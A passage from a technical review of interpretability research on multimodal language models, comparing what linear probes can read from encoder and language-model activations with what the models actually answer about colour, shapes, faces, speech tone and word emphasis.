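The tightly packed greens look like categorical perception, which the theory of category learning predicts. Savietto and colleagues leave open whether the language model's vocabulary causes the packing. The HSV wheel might also explain part of it, because equal steps around the wheel don't look equal to people and green covers a wide stretch. A network with exactly human discrimination would probably pack the greens together too. Spacing the hues by human JNDs would separate these explanations. Calculating d′ also requires the variation between images, which averaging removes, so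 the packing doesn't show that the models confuse one green with another.

### Graded colour categories

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, controlled for human colour differences when they compared eleven encoders with COLIBRI, a model of colour categories fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI gives each colour a degree of membership in 86 categories, so a colour can be mostly red and partly dark red.

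Their stimuli were 330 standard colour chips, shown as flat patches or shaded spheres. Across all pairs of chips, they measured three correlations: between the encoder's distances and COLIBRI's (r_ec), between the encoder's distances and a standard formula for perceived colour difference (r_ed), and between COLIBRI's distances and that formula (r_cd). They then calculated how well the encoder matched COLIBRI beyond what colour difference explains:

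r = (r_ec − r_ed r_cd) / √[(1 − r_ed²)(1 − r_cd²)].

On the spheres, the large version of MAE matched COLIBRI best, with a correlation of 0.67 before correction and 0.47 after. The best scores among the other types of encoder were 0.58 before correction and 0.28 after, and OpenCLIP's corrected score was about zero. Encoders trained with text matched COLIBRI well in their early layers but steadily less well in later ones, while MAE continued to match it through the final layer. This fits MAE's strong results in the reconstruction experiments.

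Even after the correction, MAE might match COLIBRI because it preserves pixels' red, green and blue values, rather than because it groups colours as people do. MAE learned to restore pixels, and COLIBRI computes its categories from hue, saturation and intensity, which are simple functions of those values. Controlling for distance in red, green and blue as well would test this.

### From shades to names

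Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured how much of this detail appears in the colour names models give. They showed open vision-language models 957 plain colour samples and collected 100 answers for each. Five models shared 21 terms, including "teal", "peach" and "lavender", which accounted for 67.7% of all answers.

Qwen2.5 used more specific colour names than GLM-4.1V, distinguishing "light blue" from "dark blue" where GLM-4.1V called a wide range of blues "blue". But Qwen2.5 was also less consistent. Only 2 of its colour names had a sample that received the same name in all 100 answers, compared with 24 for GLM-4.1V. Qwen2.5's larger vocabulary may therefore carry less information than it seems to.

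These names depend on the language model as well as the visual encoder. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared models in the InternVL family that had the same visual encoder but language models of different sizes, and found that their colour vocabularies differed. The language of the question mattered too, as the models shared 22 terms in Chinese but only 6 or 7 in French, Italian and Portuguese. The prompt asked for everyday language and ruled out six-digit colour codes, so the answers show only which names the models tend to use.

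### Warping at 10 and 100

Evidence from numbers complicates the idea that words such as "green" produce the warping. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, recorded the activations of six language models for numbers in ordinary sentences. One prediction was that the distance between two numbers depends on the difference between their logarithms. A rival prediction added a fixed amount whenever the numbers had different numbers of digits:

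d(x, y) = |log x − log y| + λB,

where B is 1 if only one of the numbers is below 10 and 0 otherwise, and λ was set to 1 in advance.

The rival prediction fitted better in every layer of the main analysis, for all six models. The same happened at 100, where the improvement was about 4 to 13 times as large. It did not happen at 15, an arbitrary point, or between temperatures that people call cold and hot. Having words for two categories was therefore not enough to warp the activations, at least for categories as vague as cold and hot.

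Cacioli attributes the warping to the written form of numbers. An extra digit adds a character and, in most of the models, an extra token. Llama 3 encodes both 9 and 10 as single tokens, but its activations were warped too, so Cacioli infers that the extra character is enough to cause the warping. But Llama receives only tokens, not characters, so it must have learned the difference in digit count from how numbers appear in text. The version of Llama without instruction training also showed the warping, which fits this explanation.

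The warping was present even in models that couldn't sort numbers by whether they had one digit or two, which only Gemma and Qwen could do. Four models answered "Which is larger?" correctly at least 99.9% of the time, so Cacioli could not use d′ to test whether pairs across the boundary were easier to tell apart. When performance is almost perfect, d′ no longer distinguishes easy pairs from slightly harder ones. However, in five of the six models, confidence was higher for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary.

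In Llama, Cacioli also changed the activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. The effect on confidence was large at layer 5 but only about a thirtieth as large at layer 16, although the warping was clear there. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast between representation and performance. Llama and Mistral arranged durations and spatial distances on a logarithmic scale as clearly as they did numbers, but did no better than chance when asked to compare two durations or two distances.

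## Comparing what models encode with what they answer

A model can represent a difference and still answer incorrectly when asked about it, so researchers need to test its representations and its answers on the same task. They usually pose the task in words and score the model's answers, then try to solve it with a direct readout of the model's activations. If the readout succeeds where the answers fail, the activations contain a detail that the model did not use or could not report.

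### One task, two scores

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) compared vision-language models' answers on several simple shape tasks with what linear probes could detect in their encoders' activations. In one task, the models had to judge whether two circles overlapped. They often failed when the gap between the circles was small, although probes trained to sort the activations into "overlapping" and "separate" showed that the encoders had recorded enough to answer.

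A gap between the two scores can have several causes. The language model may receive the detail in a form it can't use, misread the question, or favour one answer whatever the picture shows. It may also never have learned the task, whereas the probe was trained on it. The size of the gap is hard to interpret until a study has ruled some of these out.

### Six visual tasks

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) uses six tasks that need good perception but no expert knowledge. In three of them, the model sees one picture with a marked point and another with four, and has to pick which of the four matches the first. In low-level matching, the match is the same spot in the same scene under different light or from another viewpoint. In semantic correspondence, it is the same part of a similar object, such as the left leg of another animal. In object affordance, it is a part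 with the same function, such as a handle. In the other three tasks, the model has to say which of two objects is nearer the camera, which of two paintings shares the style of a third, or which of three or four pictures shows a different object from the rest.

Most of the readouts are simple. For the matching tasks, the researchers took the encoder's vectors at the marked points and chose the option whose vector made the smallest angle with the reference point's vector. For the odd-one-out task, they chose the picture whose overall vector was least similar to the others. For style, they compared which features tended to occur together in each painting, ignoring where they occurred. Only the depth task required training a decoder, which estimates how far away each part of a scene is.

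They applied these readouts to four encoders: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a classifier trained on ImageNet. They then put the same tasks to four vision-language models, each of which joined one of these encoders to the language model Vicuna. The encoders' weights were the same in both tests. These are the results for DINOv2, in per cent:

| Task | Guessing | Encoder readout | Model's answers | Model's answers to a blank picture |
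|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Depth | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Odd one out | about 33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The other encoders gave similar results. The gap between readout and answers, averaged over all four encoders, ranged from about 15 percentage points for semantic correspondence to about 45 for low-level matching. The models also chose each letter about as often with a blank picture as with the real one, so their answers mostly reflected a bias toward certain letters. Such a bias can push a score below chance if the favoured letter is seldom correct.

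DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it did not come first on any of them. Engineers who rank encoders by how well the finished models perform may therefore reject an encoder that holds more detail than the alternatives.

Some of the gap comes from the set-up. According to Fu and colleagues, only the projector in these models was trained on images, while Vicuna was trained only on text. It is not surprising that such a language model uses visual tokens poorly. But InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL also showed a gap, even though their developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

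The readout had another advantage in the matching tasks, because the researchers gave it the locations of the marked points. The model had to find the points, read their labels and determine what counted as a match. It also received the pictures stitched into one image. To check the effect of stitching, the researchers tested models that accept several pictures separately on the odd-one-out task. Qwen-VL scored 43%, and LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3 stayed near the guessing rate, while the encoder readouts in the main experiment scored between 48% and 60%.

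### Looking for the loss layer by layer

To find out where the detail disappears, Fu and colleagues repeated the readouts for the three matching tasks and art style, using the visual tokens as they left the projector and at each layer of the language model. Accuracy generally held up until the last layer, where it fell sharply for DINOv2 on object affordance and art style. The detail therefore survived the projector and most of the language model.

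Other tasks show an earlier decline. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested segmentation, or working out which parts of a picture belong to which object. The relevant information in the visual tokens increased gradually over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers, then dropped steeply.

Both studies read information from the image positions in the sequence, but the model produces its answer at the end of the text. A detail may remain readable at its original position in every layer without attention ever copying it to the end. The layer-by-layer test largely rules out the projector as the source of the problem, but it does not show how much of the detail was available when the model produced its answer.

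Fu and colleagues then tested whether a better prompt would help. They placed one, five or ten trainable vectors before the question and fitted them on 1,000 examples of the task, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One vector improved the scores slightly, and adding more made little difference. Since these vectors can act as prompts that no one could write in words, poor wording is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

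Training the language model helped much more. The researchers trained the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million parameters in each case. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. It also removed much of the model's preference for certain answer letters. On semantic correspondence, about 34% of the original model's answers would have had to change for each letter to appear as often as it should. This figure fell to 8% after training the language model, but was 39% after training the encoder.

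After this training, the language model attended more to the marked points, especially in layers 4 to 6, so part of the original problem was probably that it did not attend to the right places. Misplaced attention does not explain every error, however. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that models often encode reliable evidence but underuse it, and that highlighting the regions their deep layers attend to improves their answers without any training.

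Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. The training experiment supports this but does not prove it, because training the language model might be the easiest way to teach a new task even if the original fault lay elsewhere. Keeping the number of trained parameters equal reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Probes before and after the language model

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured the loss at more points. They trained linear probes on the outputs of the encoder and projector and on the language model's final vectors, and also scored the model's written answers to multiple-choice questions. As a control, they trained probes on shuffled labels to check whether a probe could learn the task regardless of what the activations contained.

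On everyday objects from the Pascal VOC photographs, BLIP-2, an older vision-language model, scored 98.0% after the encoder, 99.0% after the projector and 57.6% at the language model's output. Only 38.0% of its written answers were right. Some of this loss has little to do with vision, because BLIP-2 had no training in following instructions. InstructBLIP, a version with that training, scored 95.0% at the output and 70.0% in its answers.

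LLaVA-1.5 shows how much the loss depends on the task. These are the scores, in per cent, for its version with 7 billion parameters:

| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Output probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
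| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

LLaVA names everyday objects almost as well as a probe can, but does far worse on breeds and species. On dog breeds, guessing would give 6.6%, and Vicuna scored 11.6% without seeing the picture, so the picture added only about eight points to LLaVA's score.

The output probe also did badly on breeds, which seems to conflict with the finding that visual tokens keep their detail through most of the language model. But Chandhok and colleagues averaged the output vectors before training the probe, which could easily hide breed information present at only a few positions. The output vectors also come from the last layer, where Fu and colleagues saw the sharpest drops.

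Chandhok and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data. Only 0.17% of the examples used to train LLaVA to answer questions were about dog breeds, so the model had little chance to connect what the encoder records with the breed names it learned from text. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) also emphasizes names, proposing that models bypass visual comparison when they can name what they see. A larger language model helped but did not close the gap. In LLaVA-NeXT, going from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of written answers on breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the encoder probe stayed at about 90%.

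Simplifying the images by replacing cluttered backgrounds with plain black or white raised the accuracy of probes on the encoder and projector by about 11 or 12 points, but usually raised the accuracy of the models' answers by only 4 or 5.

### How far the encoder is to blame

The last row of the table reverses the pattern, with LLaVA answering questions about spatial arrangement more accurately than the encoder probe. The difference was larger for the 13-billion-parameter version, which scored 74.0% against the probe's 50.5%. Vicuna without a picture scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so LLaVA must have obtained the arrangement from the picture. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures spatial arrangement poorly and that the language model makes up for some of the loss.

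But the language model learns about the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's full output must have held enough information to support 74.0% accuracy. The probe probably missed this information because the researchers first averaged the vectors from all parts of the picture, which makes it hard to recover which object was on the left. The language model receives the vectors separately. The result is better evidence that the encoder stores arrangement in a form that is hard to read than that it doesn't store it.

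Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, give the encoder a larger role. They tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about ImageNet objects, flowers, pets and food, with wrong options chosen to be as tempting as possible. Instead of training a probe, they paired each model's image encoder with the text encoder it was trained alongside and chose the label that best matched the picture. Molmo, an open model, scored 68.4%, while its encoder scored 86.7%. Qwen2-VL came within 4.6 points of its encoder, so the gap can be small. CLIP-style encoders have an advantage on this test because they were trained to match pictures with short texts.

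Ghosh and colleagues then built versions of LLaVA that differed in one part at a time. Replacing CLIP with a stronger encoder raised the average score by 4.5 points on these fine-grained tests but by only 1.2 on general tests. Replacing Vicuna with a newer language model, Qwen2-7B, raised both averages by about 7.5 points. The stronger encoder therefore helped mainly on fine-grained tests, but the newer language model helped more even there. Training the language model along with the projector on image captions, rather than the projector alone, also added 5.5 points on the fine-grained tests. Without any caption training, the stronger encoder added only 2.8 points on those tests and lowered the general scores.

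*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found several bottlenecks using a much larger benchmark of about a million questions on 280,000 images. On multiple-choice questions about birds, the open model InternVL3 got 99.8% right when it only had to tell birds from other classes of animal, 90.8% when it had to pick the genus, and 61.2% when it had to pick between species in the same genus. It was also poor at describing the features that separate species. On questions about the colour of body parts, it averaged 47.4%, ranging from 84.6% for eyes to 28.8% for the upper parts of the body.

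To locate the problem, Yu and colleagues compared answers with linear probes on the models' visual features. Their results differ sharply between subjects:

| Model | Aircraft photographs: answers | Aircraft photographs: probe | Remote-sensing images: answers | Remote-sensing images: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 58.8 | 62.5 | 60.3 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.8 | 62.1 | 70.1 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.3 | 55.7 | 71.3 | 96.0 |

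Yu and colleagues infer that the visual features limit the models' performance on ordinary aircraft photographs, while a poor grasp of what the features mean limits it on remote-sensing images. Only the second inference is convincing, because the models answered multiple-choice questions, whereas the probe had to choose among all the categories in the dataset. A probe that scores 62% against many alternatives may be extracting more information than a model that scores 95% against a few, so the aircraft results don't show that the features are weak. On the remote-sensing images, the probe did better than the models even though its task was harder. The researchers suggest that such images and their categories are rare in the models' training data, and training on specialized examples improved the answers considerably.

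They also tested whether names are linked to visual detail by asking models that can draw for pictures of particular bird species, then having a probe classify the results. For BAGEL, one of these models, the probe identified the species in 82.4% of real photographs but only 36.6% of generated pictures. The model's internal features could distinguish the species, but the species' names did not reliably lead it to draw the right visual details. Limited drawing ability could explain some of the difference.

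### What a language model can repair

If encoders lose or scramble some detail, a language model might still be able to reconstruct it. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested this with parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. A patch of fur is hard to identify by itself, so the model has to combine it with its surroundings. The researchers applied the logit lens to the visual tokens covering each part and checked how high the part's name ranked among all the words and word pieces in the vocabulary:

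score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size).

For a vocabulary of 32,000, a score of 0.8 means the name ranks about eighth. The study focused on LLaVA-type models, which averaged about 0.8 or more.

The researchers then stopped the tokens for the part from drawing on the rest of the picture. The score hardly changed when they did this only in the language model, so the encoder had normally combined the patches already. The score collapsed when they did it in both the encoder and the language model. When they did it only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss by combining the patches itself, although the smaller models recovered less.

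Takishita and colleagues show that the division of labour between the model's two parts is flexible. But the language model could repair the representation of an ear only because the other tokens still contained information about the rest of the cat. It could not restore a shade or texture that was missing from all the tokens. The test measures whether part names can be read from the visual tokens, but a model might still fail to use them in an answer.

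### Tone of voice

Audio-language models show a similar gap. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used recordings of four speakers reading the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering, so the words don't reveal the style. The researchers trained linear probes on three speakers and tested them on the fourth to keep the probes from succeeding by memorizing how a particular person sounds.

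In the late layers of the audio encoders, the probes identified the style 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 14.3% by guessing. When asked to describe the speaker's tone, Qwen2-Audio named the right style for 19.7% of recordings, Chroma for 22.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni for 53.7%. The models differed most on whispering, which Qwen2.5-Omni named correctly 93.9% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 1.2% of the time.

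Lost information probably doesn't explain Qwen2-Audio's failure. Probes on its audio tokens identified the style 78% to 80% of the time at every layer of its language model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which answered much better, probe accuracy fell from 81% to 74% across the layers. Qwen2-Audio therefore used the style information less, even though that information was more readable in its last layer than in Qwen2.5-Omni's.

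To see what the answers depended on instead, Koduru and colleagues measured how much the reported tone revealed about the words and how much it revealed about the speaking style. They used normalized mutual information (NMI), which rescales mutual information to run from 0 to 1, and combined the two values in a ratio:

leakage = NMI(tone, words) / [NMI(tone, words) + NMI(tone, style)].

A ratio near 1 means the reported tone follows the words, and a ratio near 0 means it follows the voice. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.98, Chroma 0.84 and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.27. For the sentence "Go to hell!", Chroma reported anger in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing. Having many more sentences than styles biases the ratio upwards, but the models kept the same order when the researchers sorted the sentences into seven groups to match the number of styles.

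Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni have nearly identical encoders, but Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech. Koduru and colleagues think that this training made it attend to the voice. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways. Only training otherwise identical models with and without speech production would settle the question.

Scoring also widens the gap. The models answered in their own words, and software matched them to fixed categories. When Qwen2.5-Omni described sad speech as "sleepy", it had probably detected the slow, quiet delivery, but the answer was marked wrong. This affects Qwen2.5-Omni more than a model that names the same tone for every version of a sentence.

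### Word emphasis

Emphasis is a finer detail than tone because it varies from word to word. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, used audiobook recordings in which software had graded each word as not emphasized, emphasized or very emphasized, based on pitch, loudness and duration. A linear probe on the language model inside Qwen2-Audio assigned the right grade to 74.4% of words. When the researchers played the recording to the instruction-tuned version and asked it for the grades, it got 39.2% right. It got 43.1% right without the recording, and calling every word "not emphasized" would have scored 48.0%.

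This is weak evidence that the model ignored the audio, because it seems to have failed the task entirely. When the researchers allowed free-form answers about 20 sentences, the model only repeated the numbered words for 14 of them.

The result was clearer for Qwen3.8 27B, a newer language model that received only the text and had to predict where a reader would put the emphasis. A probe on its activations scored 66.7%. The model's own answers scored 58.6% without examples and 62.0% with 500 examples in the prompt, which is no better than always giving each word its most common grade. Larger commercial models did no better when asked, with 60.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 58.8% for GPT-5.5 on a smaller sample.

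The probe learned from far more labelled words than the prompt contained, which could make the comparison unfair. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that a probe is a measuring instrument and that training it adds nothing to the model. To check how much the probe could learn by itself, they trained the same kind of probe on the vectors that represent each word before the model processes its context. This second probe scored 62.9%, so the first probe's remaining 3.8 points came from information about context in the model's activations.

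The reply successfully defends the claim that the information is present. It doesn't show that the model had a fair chance to report it, because the probe also learned the software's definition of emphasis. The researchers think the model probably describes a sensible reading of the sentence rather than the one in the recording. Two people reading the same text received the same grade for only 63.8% of words, so there is often more than one sensible reading.

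The model's answers also contained some of the information in its internal representations. The researchers paired occurrences of the same word, one emphasized and one not, and checked which the model considered more likely to be emphasized. Guessing gives 0.50. The model's answers scored 0.63 and the probe 0.69, while a probe that saw no context scored 0.52. By this measure, the answers contained more than half of what the probe found about context.

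### Giving the model the same training as the probe

A more direct way to make the comparison fair is to train the model on the same examples as the probe. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) did this with objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks. The model sees each object from two opposite sides and has to count the blocks of each of twelve colours. The answer is correct only if all twelve counts are right.

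People got 93.3% of these questions right, and the best of 16 models got 7.2%. The models included GPT-5, Grok-4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the failure is not confined to small open models. The failure is specific to this kind of task, since the best models beat people at judging whether an object would fit into a container. But outside researchers can't read the activations of these commercial models, so they can't tell whether the models fail to encode the counts or fail to use them.

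The researchers could make that distinction for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Probes trained on 800 other objects recovered every count from the vectors entering the language model for 65.0% of the test objects, while the model's own answers were right for 3.0%. The researchers then trained the language model on the same 800 objects, leaving the encoder unchanged, and its accuracy rose to 68.6%. The encoder had therefore already supplied the information needed, and most of the original gap arose because the language model had not learned to use it for this task.

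Colour names caused some of the errors. When the researchers laid the same blocks out as flat tiles, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 52.4%, and treating gold and yellow as one colour raised it to 89.8%. The probe had to count gold and yellow separately to get a fully correct answer, so its success on the harder 3D views suggests the activations usually distinguish the two.

Training the model on the counts did not enable it to use them for other questions. The trained model correctly identified an object's most common colours 35.0% of the time from the pictures, and 74.2% of the time when the researchers gave it its own counts as text. For objects whose blocks it had counted perfectly, the figures were 40.8% from the pictures and 99.4% from the written counts.

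## Interventions that test why encoded detail goes unused

The model that counted coloured blocks learned to use the counts after training on only 800 objects, so its main problem had not been missing detail. *VLMs Need Words* proposes that vision-language models tend to match things by name. Given pictures of two bicycles, a model might match the pedals because it can label both "pedal", but fail to match a part that has no name. The researchers tested this by comparing how models matched things with and without names, then by teaching models new names.

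### Points with and without names

The researchers used Fu and colleagues' semantic correspondence task, in which guessing is right 25% of the time, with photographs from the SPair-71k collection. They sorted the reference points by hand into a named set, with 11,362 questions, and an unnamed set, with 11,792. The named set included pedals, seats and handlebars, while the unnamed set included places such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem.

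Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning in words. The readout again chose the option most similar to the reference, this time using the language model's activations for a 30 by 30 pixel square around each point. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Points | Direct answer | After reasoning | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Named | 36.6 | 57.4 | 68.7 |
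| Qwen3-VL-2B | Unnamed | 32.4 | 42.2 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Named | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unnamed | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Named | 34.3 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Unnamed | 28.2 | 34.4 | 51.1 |

After reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B came within 3.3 points of the readout on named points but fell 13.7 points short on unnamed ones. Reasoning also helped more when the points had names. In their written reasoning, the models named the part and then looked for the same name among the options.

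Unnamed points also seem harder to match visually, since the readout's score fell by 7 points. The score for Qwen3-VL-8B's answers fell by 17.4 points, so the extra difficulty probably explains only part of the drop. In InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B, the gap between the readout and the direct answers was instead larger for named points, but both models' direct answers were close to chance.

The researchers gave the readout the locations of the points, as in Fu and colleagues' tests, and reported its score for whichever layer did best. The gaps therefore exaggerate how much detail the model fails to use. But the readout had these advantages for both named and unnamed points, so they don't obviously explain the difference between the two.

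### Invented shapes and unknown faces

Photographs differ in many ways besides whether their parts have names, so the researchers also made two simpler tests. In the first, models matched either ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, or "squiggles", which a program drew by fitting a smooth curve through random points. In the second, models matched either faces of East Asian male celebrities or AI-generated faces of invented people. An image generator made four pictures of each person in different poses and lighting, and each model's celebrity set included only people it could name.

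| Model | Items | Direct answer | After reasoning | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Common shapes | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Squiggles | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Celebrities | 77.1 | 59.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Unknown faces | 41.1 | 37.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Celebrities | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
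| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B matched common shapes almost perfectly but matched only 57.1% of squiggles correctly, and reasoning in words lowered that to 37.7%. In one example, the 2B model wrote that the reference squiggle had a "roof-like" top, described an incorrect option the same way, and chose it. A vague description can fit several squiggles, so relying on the description can be worse than answering directly.

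The face results are weaker evidence for the naming hypothesis. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap between the best answers and the readout was about the same for celebrities (7.6 points) as for unknown faces (8.4 points). Verbal reasoning can also lower performance when names are available. It reduced the 2B model's score on celebrities by 17.9 points, although the model could name them all.

The logit lens gives some idea of what happens inside the models. For a visual token from a picture of a star, Gemma3-12B's top word was an unrelated one such as "and" or "in" until about layer 30. It then became "triangle" and "pointed", and by about layer 34 it was "star". For one squiggle, the lens gave "legs". To compare whole items, the researchers collected the top words for each item's visual tokens and measured how little two sets of words, A and B, overlapped:

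distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The distance is 0 when two items produce the same words and 1 when they share none. It was consistently higher for known shapes and faces than for unknown ones, from layer 4 onwards in both Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The words in the activations therefore differ more between known items, but this alone doesn't show that the models use those words to match the items.

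### Teaching names and teaching the task

If models fail on squiggles because they have no names for them, teaching the models names should help. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma3-4B to name squiggles. The training questions, such as "What is this shape called?", were about single pictures, and none required comparing two pictures. The names were ordinary objects ("cup", "anchor"), people's names ("John", "Mary") or random strings of six characters.

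Learning names for the squiggles helped both models match them. Qwen's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with object names, 70.2% with people's names and 62.8% with random strings. Gemma's rose from 30.5% to 65.1% with random strings, 50.5% with object names and 41.0% with people's names. After this training, Qwen used the names to match squiggles in its written reasoning, for example writing that the reference and option D were both bricks.

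This is good evidence that names are enough to improve matching. But the readout's accuracy also increased, so training had made the squiggles' representations easier to tell apart. Some of the improvement may have come from this change rather than from better use of detail that was already there.

The researchers then trained fresh copies of the two models on the matching task itself, using 1,000 pairs of pictures and no names. Qwen scored 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity, better than after training with any set of names. It also scored 99.0% on simple mazes, a kind of shape absent from its training, and 62.8% on the most complex mazes, where it had previously been at chance. This suggests that Qwen had not just learned private labels for its training shapes, because it would have had none for the mazes. The words the logit lens decoded for squiggles were also less distinct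 in this model than in the one trained on object names, although this model matched squiggles more accurately.

Training on squiggles also helped with faces and photographs. Qwen's direct accuracy rose from 41.1% to 60.4% on unknown faces and from 77.1% to 89.8% on celebrities. On the bicycle-type questions, accuracy rose by 15.7 percentage points for named points but only 5.7 for unnamed ones. Training in purely visual comparison should have helped with unnamed points at least as much, so the model may still have relied partly on names on these questions.

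### A readout without extra help

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) repeated the shape test with a probe that had no information about where the shapes were. The probe read only the activation at the position where the model produces its answer. Zhang also corrected the model's answers for any bias toward particular letters.

In this version of the test, the matching shapes are exact copies. A readout that compares the marked regions does almost perfectly even at the encoder's output, because identical pixels give very similar vectors. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how finely the model represents shapes. The probe at the answer position is more informative. It found the right answer 64% of the time, while Qwen3-VL-8B itself chose the right squiggle 41% of the time.

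The gap for shapes with names differed by only 1.8 points. Names raised both the probe's and the model's scores, which suggests that they helped Qwen3-VL-8B compare the shapes but not use the result. The evidence is less clear for Qwen3-VL-2B. Correcting for letter preferences removed its gap for named shapes but left a 6-point gap for squiggles, so names may affect how this model uses the comparison.

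The models had a different problem with the photographs from SPair-71k. The probe at the answer position did no better than the models' own answers, but a readout of the visual tokens scored 14 to 26 points higher than that probe in three models. The tokens contain the information needed to match the points, but the result of a comparison never reaches the position that produces the answer.

Encoders process the two pictures separately, so the comparison has to happen in the language model, where tokens from the second picture can attend to the first. Each layer's attention is divided among parallel units called heads. Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B whose attention linked matching shapes. Spreading their attention evenly over the first picture, without changing its total amount, reduced accuracy by 17.2 points on squiggles. The drop was 32.2 points when the model had to find the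 same spot in two views of one scene, but 2.2 points on SPair-71k, where the untrained model evidently made little use of these heads.

Zhang then trained only the parts of these heads that determine where they attend, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 SPair-71k questions. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, and spreading a similar number of trainable parameters over all layers raised it to 79.2%. The chosen heads have a small advantage over random ones, but most of the improvement does not depend on them. A language model seems able to learn this comparison quickly in more than one part of its network.

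### Whether a readable answer affects the output

Zhang also tested whether the model used the signal that the probe had found in the squiggle test. Removing that part of the activation, or doubling or quadrupling it, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Pushing the activation at the same layer towards a different answer letter sometimes changed the answer, so the layer could affect the output. The activation contained the information, but the model apparently did not use it to answer.

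In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Genpei Zhang (2026) reports a similar disconnect on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. In 68% to 91% of cases where three models answered wrongly, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first in at least one middle layer. But patching in activations from other pictures at those layers almost never corrected the answer, failing in all 50 attempts on LLaVA-1.5 and all 44 on Qwen2.5-VL.

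Neither half of this result is convincing. The middle layers favoured "yes" in at least 95% of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". These layers may have favoured "yes" whatever the picture contained. The patching test was also very unlikely to succeed, because it tried to correct a wrong "no" by copying in an activation from a picture for which "no" was the right answer, and counted a success only if the output became "yes".

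Models do use some of the detail that probes can read. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested this on diagrams of nodes and edges by taking the activations from which probes could best read a property and replacing them with an average over the dataset. All four models became less accurate at questions about node colour, node shape and edge colour. Replacing a whole activation also removes whatever else it contains, but the models clearly depended on something at those positions.

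### How audio-language models use prosody

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) traced prosody (the melody, rhythm and stress of speech) through four audio-language models. They used recordings of people saying the same or nearly the same words as a question and as a statement, or in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices, so the words gave little or no help in telling the recordings apart.

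They first trained linear probes on the encoders and projectors and tested them on speakers who were not in the probes' training data. They repeated this on encoders with random weights to see how much a probe could pick up without any learned representation of speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, probes on the projector's output correctly distinguished questions from statements 71% to 81% of the time, and the four emotions 69% to 72% of the time on VESUS, a set of about 10,000 recordings by ten actors. These scores were 19 to 32 points higher than those for random encoders.

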